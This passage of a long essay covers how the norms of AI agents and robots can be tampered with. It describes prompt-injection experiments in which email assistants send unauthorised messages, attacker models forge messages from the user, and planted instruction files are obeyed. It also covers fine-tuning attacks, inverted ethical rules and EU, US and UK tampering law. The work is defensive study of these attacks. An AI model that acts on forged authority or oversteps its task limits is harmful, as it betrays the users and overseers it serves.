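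UCSF's guide *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* lists the levels in the December 2025 version as root, system, developer and user. The root and system levels hold OpenAI's hard rules, which neither users nor developers (the businesses and programmers who build products on the model) can override. Defaults have less authority than the user. For example, the model normally avoids insulting people, but it should generally make fun of a user who asks it to. If the user asks for help making a bomb, a hard rule applies and the model should refuse.

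Quoted text, files and web search results have no authority by default. The first *Model Spec* (2024) told models to treat any instructions in such material as information. If a shop's chatbot reads a web page that tells it to approve every refund, it may report the instruction but shouldn't obey it.

Ranking sources by authority makes many decisions easier. The chatbot doesn't have to work out whether the author of the web page is hostile, because the page can't change the refund policy even if the author means well. But the ranking protects the norms only from people with less authority than the norms' owner. When somebody altered Grok's system prompt, the new text had the authority of a system prompt, so a model that followed its ranking perfectly would have obeyed it.

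### How reliably models keep to the ranking

Models learn through training to rank instructions by authority, so the ranking is a tendency and can fail. In one method, described in 2024, OpenAI researchers created examples in which an instruction conflicted with one that had more authority, and trained the model to answer as if it hadn't seen the weaker instruction.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested whether an email assistant would stay within its user's instructions. The user asked only for a summary, so the assistant shouldn't have sent anything. Half the emails claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, and the other half said that a reply would be welcome. Llama-3.3-70B replied to 54.0% of the first kind and 49.8% of the second. The false claim of permission made little difference, so the model's main problem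 was that it often ignored the limits of its task.

SecAlign, a version of the same model that its developers had trained to resist prompt injection, did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1% of the emails. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tried 4,300 conventional injections, neither model sent any emails. The researchers suggest that SecAlign had learned to resist the typical wording of injections, which the earlier emails didn't use. The system prompt told the assistant to act without checking with the user when it thought an action was appropriate, which probably raised all the reply rates.

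More recent models kept to the limits better, especially when the user stated them. In another test, a colleague's email asked for two things. One was within the assistant's job, such as updating a record, and the other was a message to someone outside the organisation, which the user hadn't approved. This is how often each model sent the unapproved message in 100 scenarios:

| Model | Limit not stated | Limit stated |
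|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 0% |

No failures in 100 scenarios is encouraging, but a model that fails 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 100. The emails also weren't designed to deceive anyone.

Earlier requests also affected the results. When a user described an assistant's job in general terms and the next message contained a request outside that job, three recent models complied in 30% to 36% of cases. When the models had first handled some ordinary requests, the rate fell to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only to about 24% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4. These ordinary requests seem to have shown the models what the job normally included. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an attacker who could influence those first requests might teach an assistant the wrong limits.

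### If the people in charge are impostors

A ranking fails when an intruder has gained the highest authority. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the character and conduct the company wants from its model Claude, addresses this case. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should stop helping and become passive if it has strong evidence that, for example, somebody has stolen its weights or somebody at Anthropic is training it without authorisation. It still shouldn't deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist retraining or shutdown, because Anthropic doesn't want Claude's opinion of who is rightfully in charge to become an excuse for doing these things.

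This policy makes a wrong refusal much less serious. In the example with 1,000 changes, a system that resisted any change it thought was hostile would resist its rightful owner about 50 times. A passive system would stop work as often, but the owner could still make the change and restart it.

However, a thief who has the weights can also fine-tune them, and the disposition to be passive is stored in the same weights as everything else. Fine-tuning attacks overcame the safety training of every open model that Hossain and colleagues tested. Passivity might stop the thief from using the model until he retrained it, but it wouldn't protect the model's norms for long.

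The model also has to recognise that it has been stolen or trained without authorisation. This can be hard because a stolen model may receive the same kinds of request as before, and a batch of poisoned training examples doesn't show who approved it. An attacker could also fake evidence of a theft to make a working model stop, which could be dangerous if people depended on it for their medicine. Requiring strong evidence makes the model harder to fool in this way, but more likely to miss a real theft.

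A system that refuses to help but doesn't resist therefore still has to tell an owner from an intruder. People can correct its mistakes more easily, but keeping intruders out is then entirely up to people and to security measures outside the model.

### The argument from forged context

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that an agent can't always tell an owner from an intruder, however well its developers train it. They start from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. It holds that whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the sender, the receiver, the person the information is about, the type of information and the conditions under which it may be passed on. For example, a laboratory may send a patient's test results to her doctor, but the doctor may not send them to the patient's employer without the patient's consent.

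Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply this to an agent's actions. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The agent should pay if that is true, but if it is false, the email is an attack. The wording can be the same in both cases, and it needn't include anything that looks like an order to a machine.

They prove a simple result about such cases. Imagine two situations in which the agent sees exactly the same information, including the results of any checks. In one the action is appropriate, and in the other an attacker has forged the context. If p is the probability that the agent acts on this information, then

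- in the attack, the agent wrongly acts with probability p;
- in the legitimate case, the agent wrongly refuses with probability 1 − p.

The two add up to 1, so at least one of them must be 50% or more. Better training can change p, but it can't reduce the sum.

The same reasoning applies when the action is to adopt a new norm. The judge in the earlier example wrongly accepted 10% of hostile changes and wrongly refused 5% of legitimate ones, which adds up to only 15%. Its error rates were this low because most hostile changes looked different from legitimate ones. If attackers imitated legitimate changes perfectly, a judge that accepted 95% of legitimate changes would also accept 95% of hostile ones. To stop 90% of the attacks, it would have to refuse 891 of the 990 legitimate changes.

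The proof assumes that the agent has no check that would distinguish the two situations, and that the attacker can forge whatever the agent hasn't verified without contradicting what it has verified. It also assumes that somebody has already settled which norm applies, since people may disagree about whether an action is appropriate even when they know all the facts. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that such pairs of situations may not exist in every system. They predict that these pairs will become more common as agents work with less supervision, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

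### Evidence that models believe forgeries

Their experiments show that attackers can already forge context well enough to deceive good models. They used a language model to write emails that would persuade an assistant to send a message its user hadn't authorised. The attacking model had up to 45 attempts in each of 150 scenarios, and could revise its email after seeing why the last attempt failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the message in 96.7% of the scenarios. With the unrevised emails, it did so in 0.67%.

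Most of the successful emails included a forged message from the user. Claude treated an ordinary claim of permission as the sender's assertion, but often took the forgery as an instruction from the user. The best emails also worked on models they hadn't been written for. Gemini 3 Pro sent the message in 92.6% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 89.3% and GPT-5.4 in 63.3%.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tried attacks meant to rely on persuasion alone, such as stressing the harm that would follow if nobody replied. These succeeded against GPT-5.2 in 79.0% of scenarios but rarely against Claude. The attacking model sometimes broke its instructions by inventing permission, so the researchers treat this result as illustrative.

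Two existing detectors were little help in separating false claims of permission from harmless invitations in the emails from the first test. They scored 0.43 and 0.59, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The detectors received only the email, so they couldn't compare its claims with what the user had asked for.

This is strong evidence that current models trust forged quotations too easily, but weaker evidence that agents will always have this problem. The assistant could do nothing but send emails, and it had instructions not to ask the user before acting. A real email program could search the user's sent mail for the quoted message. If the message wasn't there, the attack would no longer look the same as the legitimate case, and the theorem wouldn't apply.

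Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian agree that checks can help, such as cryptographic proof of the sender's identity, asking the user, and comparing claims with outside records. But they object that each check covers only some claims, and attackers can keep inventing new ones. They recommend that the model reason about the context while separate software verifies what it can.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

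Another approach is to design the system so that it doesn't take orders from untrusted text. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti and colleagues divide the work between two language models. One reads the user's request and writes a program for carrying it out, without seeing any emails or web pages. The other reads the untrusted material and extracts what the program needs, such as a date or an address, but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program and checks where each piece of information came from before allowing an action. An order in an email can't add a step to the program, however convincing it is.

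Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that such separation also stops agents from doing useful work. If an assistant can't act on anything it learns from an email, it will ignore even a genuine approval from the department head. Agents that use skills or stored memories have a similar problem, because skills and memories are supposed to contain instructions.

This objection is stronger for everyday actions than for changes to norms. A care robot has to respond all day to what residents and visitors tell it, but it seldom needs a new rule about medicines. Its designers could make it accept only signed rules sent through one channel and treat everything else as information. A forged email announcing that the manufacturer had changed the medicine rule would then have no effect. The robot would also reject a legitimate change sent the wrong way, but the manufacturer could sign it and resend it through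 the right channel.

A system meant to learn norms from conversation can't use such a strict design. Karli's assistant is useful because she can tell it what to share with her husband without signing a file. Its designers could still make it verify that the speaker is Karli and ask her to confirm anything that relaxes an earlier rule. Fixed moral axioms could block some hostile lessons no matter who is speaking, but they would also block legitimate changes that conflict with them.

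Separation also does not protect the robot from false claims, such as the nephew saying he has cancelled a dose. The robot needs to check these another way, for example by looking up the prescription in the pharmacy's records.

Even the person who signs the rules may have to decide whether a claim is true. A Moral Advisor who receives a forged complaint has much the same problem as an assistant that receives a forged email, but she can wait a day and call the patient before she changes anything.

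## Do explicit rules make a system easier to subvert?

Explicit rules probably make a system easier to subvert for an intruder who can already edit its files, because he can read the rules and see what to change. But the owner can read them too, so the change is easier to find and undo. Winfield thought the danger serious enough to doubt whether anyone should put explicit ethics into robots such as driverless cars. His argument is strongest for simple robots that understand people only through their ethical module, and much weaker for machines that need that understanding to do their jobs.

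### Winfield's argument

Winfield's 2018 Robohub article begins with the opposite case: if engineers can build ethical robots, it seems unethical not to. His reasons for doubting this are roughly as follows:

1. Explicit ethics puts a robot's behaviour under the control of a small number of rules.
2. An attacker who changes those rules can turn the robot against people.
3. An attacker can also hack a robot without explicit ethics, but will find it much harder to turn into a weapon.
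4. Explicit ethics therefore makes a robot "uniquely vulnerable".
5. In a robot that people's lives depend on, this risk may outweigh the good that the ethics would do.

This reversed his view of two years earlier, but he objected to the use of ethical robots, not to research on them. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), where several researchers separately answer the same questions, he described his work as an attempt to learn whether a computer can model moral behaviour at all. If such robots ever became practical, he wanted a public consultation first, and then stricter testing and regulation than other robots get.

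He also explained the vulnerability differently there. He accepted that people can hack any robot, but thought ethical robots were unusually vulnerable because corrupting their rules would be so dangerous. But how easily someone can turn a robot into a weapon is a separate matter from how much harm it would then do.

### Does ethics put control in a few rules?

Explicit rules made the robot in the shell game easier to subvert, because one line decided whose interests it served. But a machine without explicit ethical rules can be just as easy to redirect. In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) imagine a machine that estimates patients' blood sugar from video and offers them insulin when the estimate reaches a set level. They say this involves hardly any ethical reasoning, because the machine only applies a fixed rule. Yet somebody who lowered that level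 could make it offer insulin to patients who don't need it, which can be dangerous.

Many care robots could work in a similar way. Alejandro Rosas, one of the contributors to the 2019 paper, describes robots with rules such as "if the facts are p, do x". The programmers choose these rules for ethical reasons but leave the reasons out of the program. An intruder could edit such a rule as easily as an explicit principle, and an inspector might find the edit harder to notice, because nothing in the program would show what the rule was for.

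However, a system with explicit ethics does not have to rely on a single line. GRACE has separate rules and priorities, so reversing one of them affects only the cases that depend on it.

Winfield could reply that the insulin machine has only one way to hurt people. The inverted Ethical Layer compared every available action and chose the worst one for the player, so it could do harm in situations the attacker hadn't foreseen. This difference is real, but it isn't clear that the ethical rule causes it.

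### Rules or abilities?

Most of the danger comes from the robot's ability to predict and influence people. In their 2016 preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield pointed out that harming people effectively requires knowledge of their weaknesses, preferences, desires and emotions. An ethical robot needs the same knowledge to help people, and the rule only determines what the robot uses it for.

An ethical module can therefore give an attacker a model of how people behave and a measure of how well they are doing, which he can reverse. How much this helps him depends on what the machine could do without the module. Without one, someone who wanted a robot vacuum cleaner to manipulate its owner would have to write both parts himself. A driverless car already predicts where pedestrians will go, so he would have to write only the measure. An agent built on a language model may need only a sentence describing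 what he wants, because the model learned a great deal about people in its ordinary training. This makes Winfield's third premise less plausible for today's agents than it was in 2018.

The claim is also doubtful for crude physical attacks. The humanoid that rushed at a reporter in the Darknavy demonstration didn't need a model of what the reporter wanted. An attacker who can steer a car can drive it into a crowd whether or not the car has an ethical module. The module would help an attacker most if he wanted many machines to harm people in varied situations without anyone steering them.

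The severity of an attack depends mainly on what the machine can reach and how many copies exist. A small Nao robot with inverted ethics can make someone lose a game, but a car without any ethics can kill people. Cave and colleagues note that even small mistakes can become very serious when a manufacturer repeats them across the world, and this applies to any software that a fleet shares.

Nobody seems to have tested Winfield's comparison directly, so "uniquely vulnerable" is a judgement about how attackers would work. The shell game showed how easily someone can reverse one ethical robot, but it had no robot without an ethical module for comparison. Researchers could test the claim by building two robots with the same abilities, adding explicit ethics to only one, and asking independent teams to turn each against its user.

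### Safer, or missing a brake?

If explicit ethics is dangerous, one solution is to leave it out. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argued that engineers should build safe robots instead of "moral" ones, though they didn't discuss tampering. For example, a sensor stops a lift door from closing on people without the door having to reason about ethics. Where a sensor isn't enough, people can restrict where they use the machine. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins called for a moratorium on selling robots with supposed ethical reasoning. Winfield thought this premature, since such robots existed only as laboratory prototypes and nobody had begun to develop them commercially.

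Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reply that safety features don't cover everything a robot should do. A safe robot won't push you into a river, but it won't try to save you if you fall in. They also mention robots that have to choose between two people's safety, such as a triage nurse, and robots that have to weigh safety against something else. A robot designed only for safety might keep pressing a patient to take his medicine after he had made a considered decision to refuse it.

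Rosas went further, arguing that the dangerous robot is one that understands the world, moves around freely and has no moral directives. It would know how its actions affect people but have no reason to care. This reverses Winfield's worry, because a capable robot would still be capable after its ethics were removed.

None of this answers the argument about hacking, which isn't among the nine objections to moral machines that Formosa and Ryan respond to. A safeguard that somebody can alter to cause harm may be worse than no safeguard at all.

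Cave and colleagues reply that machines without ethical reasoning can also be corrupted, so avoiding such reasoning won't solve the problem. They suggest that adding it might even make existing systems more resilient. But they accept that if attackers could easily corrupt the technique that makes a machine ethical, that would be a strong reason not to build one.

Whether an ethical module is worth having depends on how much harm it prevents and how much it raises the risk of an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that a module prevents 50 serious injuries a year across a fleet of care robots, and that a successful attack on the fleet would cause 2,000. The module does more good than harm if it raises the yearly chance of such an attack by less than 2.5 percentage points (50 ÷ 2,000). Only the increase counts, because an attack could happen even without the module. Nobody has reliable figures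 for a real fleet. Someone who cared most about avoiding a catastrophe might reject the module even if the increase were below 2.5 points.

The answer probably differs from one machine to another. A care robot that has to deal with refusals and emergencies gains a lot from explicit ethics, and needs to understand people anyway, while a lift door gains nothing. Formosa and Ryan also favour deciding case by case, though for other reasons. Companies already sell language models with norms in both their prompts and their weights, so for these models the question of whether to build in norms is largely out of date, and the practical choice is where to keep them.

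### The case for rules that people can read

People can check explicit rules before a machine goes into use and dispute them afterwards. Susan and Michael Anderson, who also contributed to the 2019 paper, build machines that follow an ethical principle learned from cases on which ethicists agree. Each clause of the principle comes from particular cases, so a critic can ask to see those cases and argue that they don't support the clause. The same cases could help detect tampering. If an intruder deleted or reversed a clause, a routine test would show that the machine now got the cases behind it wrong.

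Readable rules matter most where results alone don't show whether a decision was right. Cave and colleagues compare two medical systems. One recommends patients for a cancer treatment, and a hospital can judge it by whether fewer of them die or fall ill. The other manages all treatment in a hospital and must decide, for example, which groups of patients to treat first. Since people disagree about the right order, the hospital would need to know the system's reasons. An attacker who altered the order could go unnoticed, because without an agreed order any single decision might look defensible.

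Engineers can also use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, note that researchers have developed such techniques for ethical governors, and they say that GRACE makes decisions easier to interpret and contest. A proof applies only to the rules the engineers checked, but if they repeated it on an altered file, it might fail and reveal the change.

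Winfield wanted robots to explain themselves, so that an elderly person could ask her care robot, "What would you do if I forget to take my medicine?" and learn what to expect. Her question could also expose a forged rule, if the answer came from the same rules that control the robot's behaviour. If a separate program wrote the explanations, an attacker could change the robot's rules without changing that program, and it would keep giving the reassuring answer. Cave and colleagues warn that a corrupted machine that was good at ethical explanations could persuade people to accept its actions.

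### The case for norms spread through weights

An intruder can't use a text editor to find and reverse a norm stored in a model's weights. He can't read the norms there, and changing a few numbers at random is unlikely to turn a helpful model into a hostile one. To change the norms, he needs training data, computing power and some skill, or access to a service that provides them. Storing the norms in weights would have stopped the edit in the shell game.

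But an attacker can train a norm away without understanding it, as the fine-tuning attacks on open models showed. Norms may also be less widely spread across a model's weights than they appear, since researchers have made a model misbehave broadly just by adding a pattern of internal activity. Such a pattern is much harder to find than a minus sign, but it may be fairly easy to apply once found.

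Secrecy also makes tampering harder for the owner to detect. Ben Byford, another contributor to the 2019 paper, observes that an ethical machine built with machine learning would be a black box even if its designers meant well. An owner who can't read the model's norms before or after they are altered has to look for the difference in its behaviour.

### Comparing the four forms

In the table, E marks an entry that rests on an experiment, an incident or a well-understood technique, and J marks a judgement.

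| Form | Access an attacker needs | Effort to alter | Detection | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | Write access to the rule file (J) | Very low if one line controls everything (E), higher with many rules (J) | Easy with an approved copy (E) | Easy: restore the copy (J) |
| Prompt text | Write access to the text, or a way to plant a false memory (E) | Low, but models don't always obey (E) | Easy with an approved copy, hard with a scanner (E) | Often quick, but the hostile text may survive in other files (E) |
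| Norms learned from people | A chance to teach the system (E) | Low without fixed axioms, higher with them (E) | Hard, because the norms are supposed to change (J) | Moderate if the system recorded who taught it what, otherwise hard (J) |
| Weights | Influence over the training data, a fine-tuning service or a copy of the weights (E) | Moderate: new examples and a training run (E) | Easy if the change came after signing, hard if it came before (E) | Easy with a clean copy (J), hard without one (E) |

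Some of the entries marked E are based on little evidence. The very low effort entry for hand-written rules comes from one laboratory robot, and the entries on learned norms rely on one small experiment and a worked calculation. The access entry for hand-written rules is a judgement, because researchers have gained full control of commercial robots but haven't rewritten the ethical rules of one. The entries in the effort column are only roughly comparable, because nobody has tested the same attackers on one system with its norms stored in four different ways.

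Still, the table suggests that no form is best against every attacker. An outsider who breaks in for an hour can do the most by editing readable rules or prompts, but an owner who keeps an approved copy can find and reverse the change. A patient attacker may prefer to poison training data, because the developer will then sign the corrupted weights as genuine. Learned norms are the most vulnerable to people with no technical skill, and the owner has no fixed copy to restore.

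### Making one change insufficient

Designers can combine forms so that corrupting one is not enough. Adam Poulsen, first author of the 2019 paper, proposes that built-in safety should always override a robot's ethical decisions. In his example, an autonomous wheelchair lets an impatient user take the controls to preserve her independence, but takes back control if she is about to hit someone. If the safety system ran on a separate computer, an attacker who corrupted the part that makes ethical decisions could take away the user's freedom but couldn't make the chair run people over.

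Batzorig and colleagues combine forms differently. They put an explicit filter between a learned policy, which proposes actions, and the machine's motors. The filter needs no access to the inside of the policy. With a single norm, it chooses the action u that minimises

(u − u₀)² + w × max(0, −φ(u))

where u₀ is the action that the policy proposed, φ(u) is negative when u breaks the norm, and w sets how heavily violations count. The first term keeps the filter from changing the action more than it needs to.

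Suppose a wheelchair has a speed limit of 1 metre per second near people, so φ(u) = 1 − u, and w is 4. If the policy proposes 2 metres per second, the penalty is 4 for keeping that speed and 1 for slowing to the limit, so the filter slows the chair.

Suppose an attacker reverses the sign, so that φ(u) = u − 1. The filter now lets 2 metres per second through and speeds the chair up to 1 if the policy proposes 0.5. This is bad, but the learned policy still makes the proposals, and its own norms may keep the chair slow. Unlike the inverted Ethical Layer, which searched for the worst outcome, the filter doesn't search for the most dangerous speed. To make the filter itself dangerous, the attacker has to change something else too, such as the limit. If he raised it to 3, the filter would speed a chair up from 0.5 to 2.5 metres per second.

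Safety overrides and speed limits restrict what a machine does, so they don't help when the harm comes from doing nothing. Formosa and Ryan describe a military design by the roboticist Ronald Arkin in which one module can update a robot's constraints only by making them stricter. An impostor using that module could stop the robot from shooting but couldn't authorize it to shoot. If a care robot had the same module, an impostor could use it to forbid the robot from giving medicine.

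Requiring two sets of norms to agree has the same weakness. Suppose the care robot has a signed rule file and a trained model with its own norms, and gives a dose only if both permit it. An attacker would have to corrupt both to make the robot give a dose that nobody prescribed, but only one to make it withhold a dose that is due. The robot should therefore call a nurse whenever the two disagree. The attacker would then have to corrupt both to cause either error, though the nurse would also have to deal with disagreements that no attacker caused.

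The two sets of norms also have to be independent. If an attacker has a 10% chance of corrupting each one, and success with one doesn't help with the other, he has a 1% chance of corrupting both. If the same root password gives access to both, his chance of corrupting both rises to about 10%.

The experiments on instruction files suggest that this protection is limited. Claude Opus 4.7 never exposed its user's login key, but it usually obeyed a planted order to install an insecure package, since a legitimate owner might have given the same order. General training can back up a rule that nearly everyone accepts, such as not stealing keys. But a care robot can't learn from general training which pills a particular resident should get at eight o'clock, so the second source for that has to be something like the pharmacy's records.

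## Who is responsible for keeping a system's norms intact?

In the European Union, the manufacturer has the main legal duty to protect a system's norms from tampering, and an intruder who changes them commits a crime. The business that uses the system has fewer duties, but it may have to compensate a customer. Several of the relevant rules don't apply until 2027 or 2028, and it is unclear how some of them treat an instruction file in plain English.

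Vanderelst and Winfield concluded in 2016 that engineers alone could not prevent the misuse of ethical robots, and that governments would have to legislate. They saw robots as tools, so responsibility for a robot's behaviour had to remain with people. They also noted that the principles proposed for robotics had not yet led to a binding code. The EU now has binding rules, but they mostly require manufacturers to do more engineering. A statute can make a manufacturer pay for leaving a robot open to intruders, though it can't keep them out itself.

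Winfield's Robohub article describes three people who might corrupt a robot's ethics: an unscrupulous manufacturer, a user or technician who chooses bad settings, and a malicious hacker. The law treats them very differently.

### The manufacturer

Winfield describes an unscrupulous manufacturer that builds unethical behaviour into a system to exploit naive or vulnerable users. He thought the main deterrent was the damage to the manufacturer's reputation if it were caught. His own example, Volkswagen, suggests that prosecution can deter companies too. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $2.8 billion.

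The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans some of this conduct. Since February 2025, companies may not sell or use an AI system that exploits people's age, disability or poverty to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A care robot that pressed confused residents to buy things would probably break this rule. Laws against tampering wouldn't help the residents, because the manufacturer is entitled to set the robot's norms.

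Winfield also mentioned BS 8611, a British guide to ethical robot design. It advises designers to look for ethical hazards, such as deception or loss of privacy, much as they already look for physical ones. He recommended it to support well-meaning manufacturers, not to defend against hackers. The British government's voluntary code of practice on AI security, from January 2025, deals with tampering more directly. It calls for developers to log changes to system prompts and publish hashes of model components. Neither document gives an injured person a right to compensation, though a court might use them to decide what a careful company would have done.

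### The user and the technician

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), comes close to Winfield's idea of a robot without adjustable settings, at least for safety. From 20 January 2027, manufacturers must prevent operators from changing a machine's settings or rules if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. They must also prevent the machine from making such changes itself as it learns. Operators could still change settings that don't affect safety, such as how a robot greets people.

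The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration, whether legitimate or not. Its log of interventions and new versions of safety software must remain available for five years after each upload. The nursing home could use this log to find out when the technician edited the medicine rule, if the rule counts as safety software. If a machine's behaviour evolves by itself, the manufacturer must ensure that people can correct the machine at all times.

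The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most connected products, treats users differently. It requires a product to protect its data, commands, programs and configuration from any change "not authorised by the user", according to *The CRA; Annexes I–VIII*, an independent guide from cyberresilienceact.eu that reproduces the Act's technical requirements. This makes sense for a phone, whose owner may configure it as she likes. But in a nursing home, the user may be a nurse who has no right to rewrite the medicine rule, and this clause wouldn't prevent her from doing so. A manufacturer can comply with both laws, but only the Machinery Regulation protects residents from a user's bad choice of settings.

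Under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, anyone who substantially modifies a product and then makes it available on the market takes on the manufacturer's duties. A reseller who rewrote the robots' rules would probably have to keep those rules secure. A nursing home that altered only its own robot would not become a manufacturer under this provision, because it isn't supplying the robot to anyone.

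### Keeping the hacker out

Article 15 of the AI Act, which the European Commission reproduces online, requires "high-risk" systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider (the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name) must take measures against poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components.

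The list of attacks in Article 15 doesn't mention altered prompts or rule files, but it only gives examples, and an intruder who edits a prompt does alter the system's outputs. The compliance guide *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes protection against tampering among the provider's tasks and gives a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Insiders are a harder case because a technician who uses his own password may be neither a third party nor someone exploiting a vulnerability.

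*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, postponed these duties. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the AI Act's general start date did not change, but Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples of stand-alone uses. A shop's chatbot or a general chatbot like Grok would not normally be high-risk.

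Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same model, so a manufacturer that sold its first robot in July 2028 could keep selling that model for years without meeting Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The Omnibus also removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 15. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an online guide, describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. That seems fair if the Commission meets the deadline. If it is late, robots will still have to meet the Machinery Regulation's existing rule on "corruption", which requires manufacturers to identify safety-critical software and data and protect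 them from accidental or intentional changes. Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard.

The Cyber Resilience Act adds duties that continue after the sale, most of which start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and when they learn of new ones they must fix them without delay and normally supply the update free of charge. Buyers must also be able to reset a product to its original state. The IOActive researchers showed that an intruder could prevent this on Nao and Pepper.

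These laws cover the three main forms of stored norms unevenly:

| Law | Robot's rule file | Prompt or instruction file | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk systems only, and not machinery directly | High-risk systems only, and not mentioned by name | High-risk systems only, with poisoning mentioned by name |
| Machinery Regulation | If the machine's safety depends on it | If it controls a machine whose safety depends on it | If they control a machine whose safety depends on them |
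| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, if the robot is a connected product | If it is part of a product that somebody sells | If they are part of a product that somebody sells |

For the care robot, much can depend on the wording. A rule that limits the speed of its arm near people is clearly critical to safety. The medicine rule is less clearly so, because the Machinery Regulation mainly covers hazards that machines create, such as hitting or crushing someone, and a robot that withholds a pill does neither. If the robot counted as a medical device, different legislation would apply.

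Chatbots on a company's own server mostly fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers remote services only when a product depends on them to work. The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. This requirement should cover tampering by an intruder who alters the weights on the developer's computers. It is less likely to cover changes to the prompt of a shop's chatbot, because the prompt belongs to the shop.

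Winfield worried most about driverless cars, but the Machinery Regulation excludes motor vehicles, and only a few articles of the AI Act apply to them directly. Carmakers must instead follow a United Nations regulation on vehicle cybersecurity, which the EU has made compulsory for new cars. The regulation requires them to show that they can manage the risk of attacks, including on software and data, throughout a vehicle's life.

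### The intruder

An intruder who edits a rule file commits a crime in most countries, even if the robot hurts no one. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish people who intentionally alter computer data without the right to do so, at least in cases that aren't minor.

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to damage a computer intentionally and without authorisation. The Act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, so changing a norm counts as damage even if the robot still runs perfectly. The maximum sentence for a first offence is normally 10 years, rising to 20 if the offence causes serious injury and to life if it causes a death.

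A person injured by the altered robot can also sue the intruder under this Act. But the Act expressly rules out suits over the negligent design or manufacture of software, so she would have to sue the manufacturer under state law. The United States also has no general federal equivalent of Article 15. Federal law requires makers of connected medical devices to plan for vulnerabilities and updates, but a care robot that only delivers pills might not count as one.

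The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 fits specification tampering particularly well. It covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a program or the reliability of data, or who is reckless about whether the act will do so. An act is unauthorised if the person has no right to decide whether it may be done and no consent from someone who has that right. The technician has consent to update the robot's maps but not its medicine rule, so he would probably be guilty.

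In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court decided that a police officer who searched a database for an improper purpose had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed to use that database. This makes it harder to prosecute insiders for looking at data. But the offence of causing damage depends on whether the damage itself was authorised, so the technician could still be guilty of that.

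Britain regulates manufacturers less broadly than the EU. Its 2022 law on connected consumer products bans universal default passwords and requires companies to say how long they will supply security updates, but it has no general rule about protecting a product's configuration. Northern Ireland may end up with stricter rules than the rest of the UK. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* lists the Omnibus's machinery article among the replacement EU laws that can apply there, though Assembly members could object to it under the Stormont Brake procedure.

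Computer-misuse law works best when someone breaks into a system. It is much less clear what crime, if any, a person commits by publishing web pages that they hope will poison a model's training data, or by telling a care robot the same lie four times. They may have been allowed to publish the pages or speak to the robot. A prosecutor might have to rely on fraud or injury laws instead, and would then need to prove what the person intended.

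### Reports and records

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that learns of a vulnerability attackers are already exploiting, or of a severe security incident, must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. These duties apply from 11 September 2026. Reporting does not in itself increase a company's liability, which removes one reason to keep quiet. The authorities can inform the public, or require the manufacturer to do so, if this would help contain the incident.

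Importers have duties too, which matters because many robots come from outside the EU. An importer that learns of a vulnerability must tell the manufacturer without undue delay and, if the risk is significant, the authorities. If the manufacturer has gone out of business, the importer must notify the authorities and, as far as possible, the users.

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as serious harm to someone's health, generally within 15 days. Providers and deployers (the businesses that use the systems) must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists automatic logging among the duties that the Omnibus postponed. Six months may be too short if the attacker made only a small change. If someone narrowed the medicine rule in January, the change might go unnoticed until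 August, and by then the home could lawfully have deleted January's logs.

California's law on frontier AI models, in force since January 2026, is unusual because it specifically mentions tampering with weights. Developers must report unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights if it results in death or injury. That clause doesn't require them to report an altered system prompt, even if it has the same result.

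### A pharmacy's altered instructions

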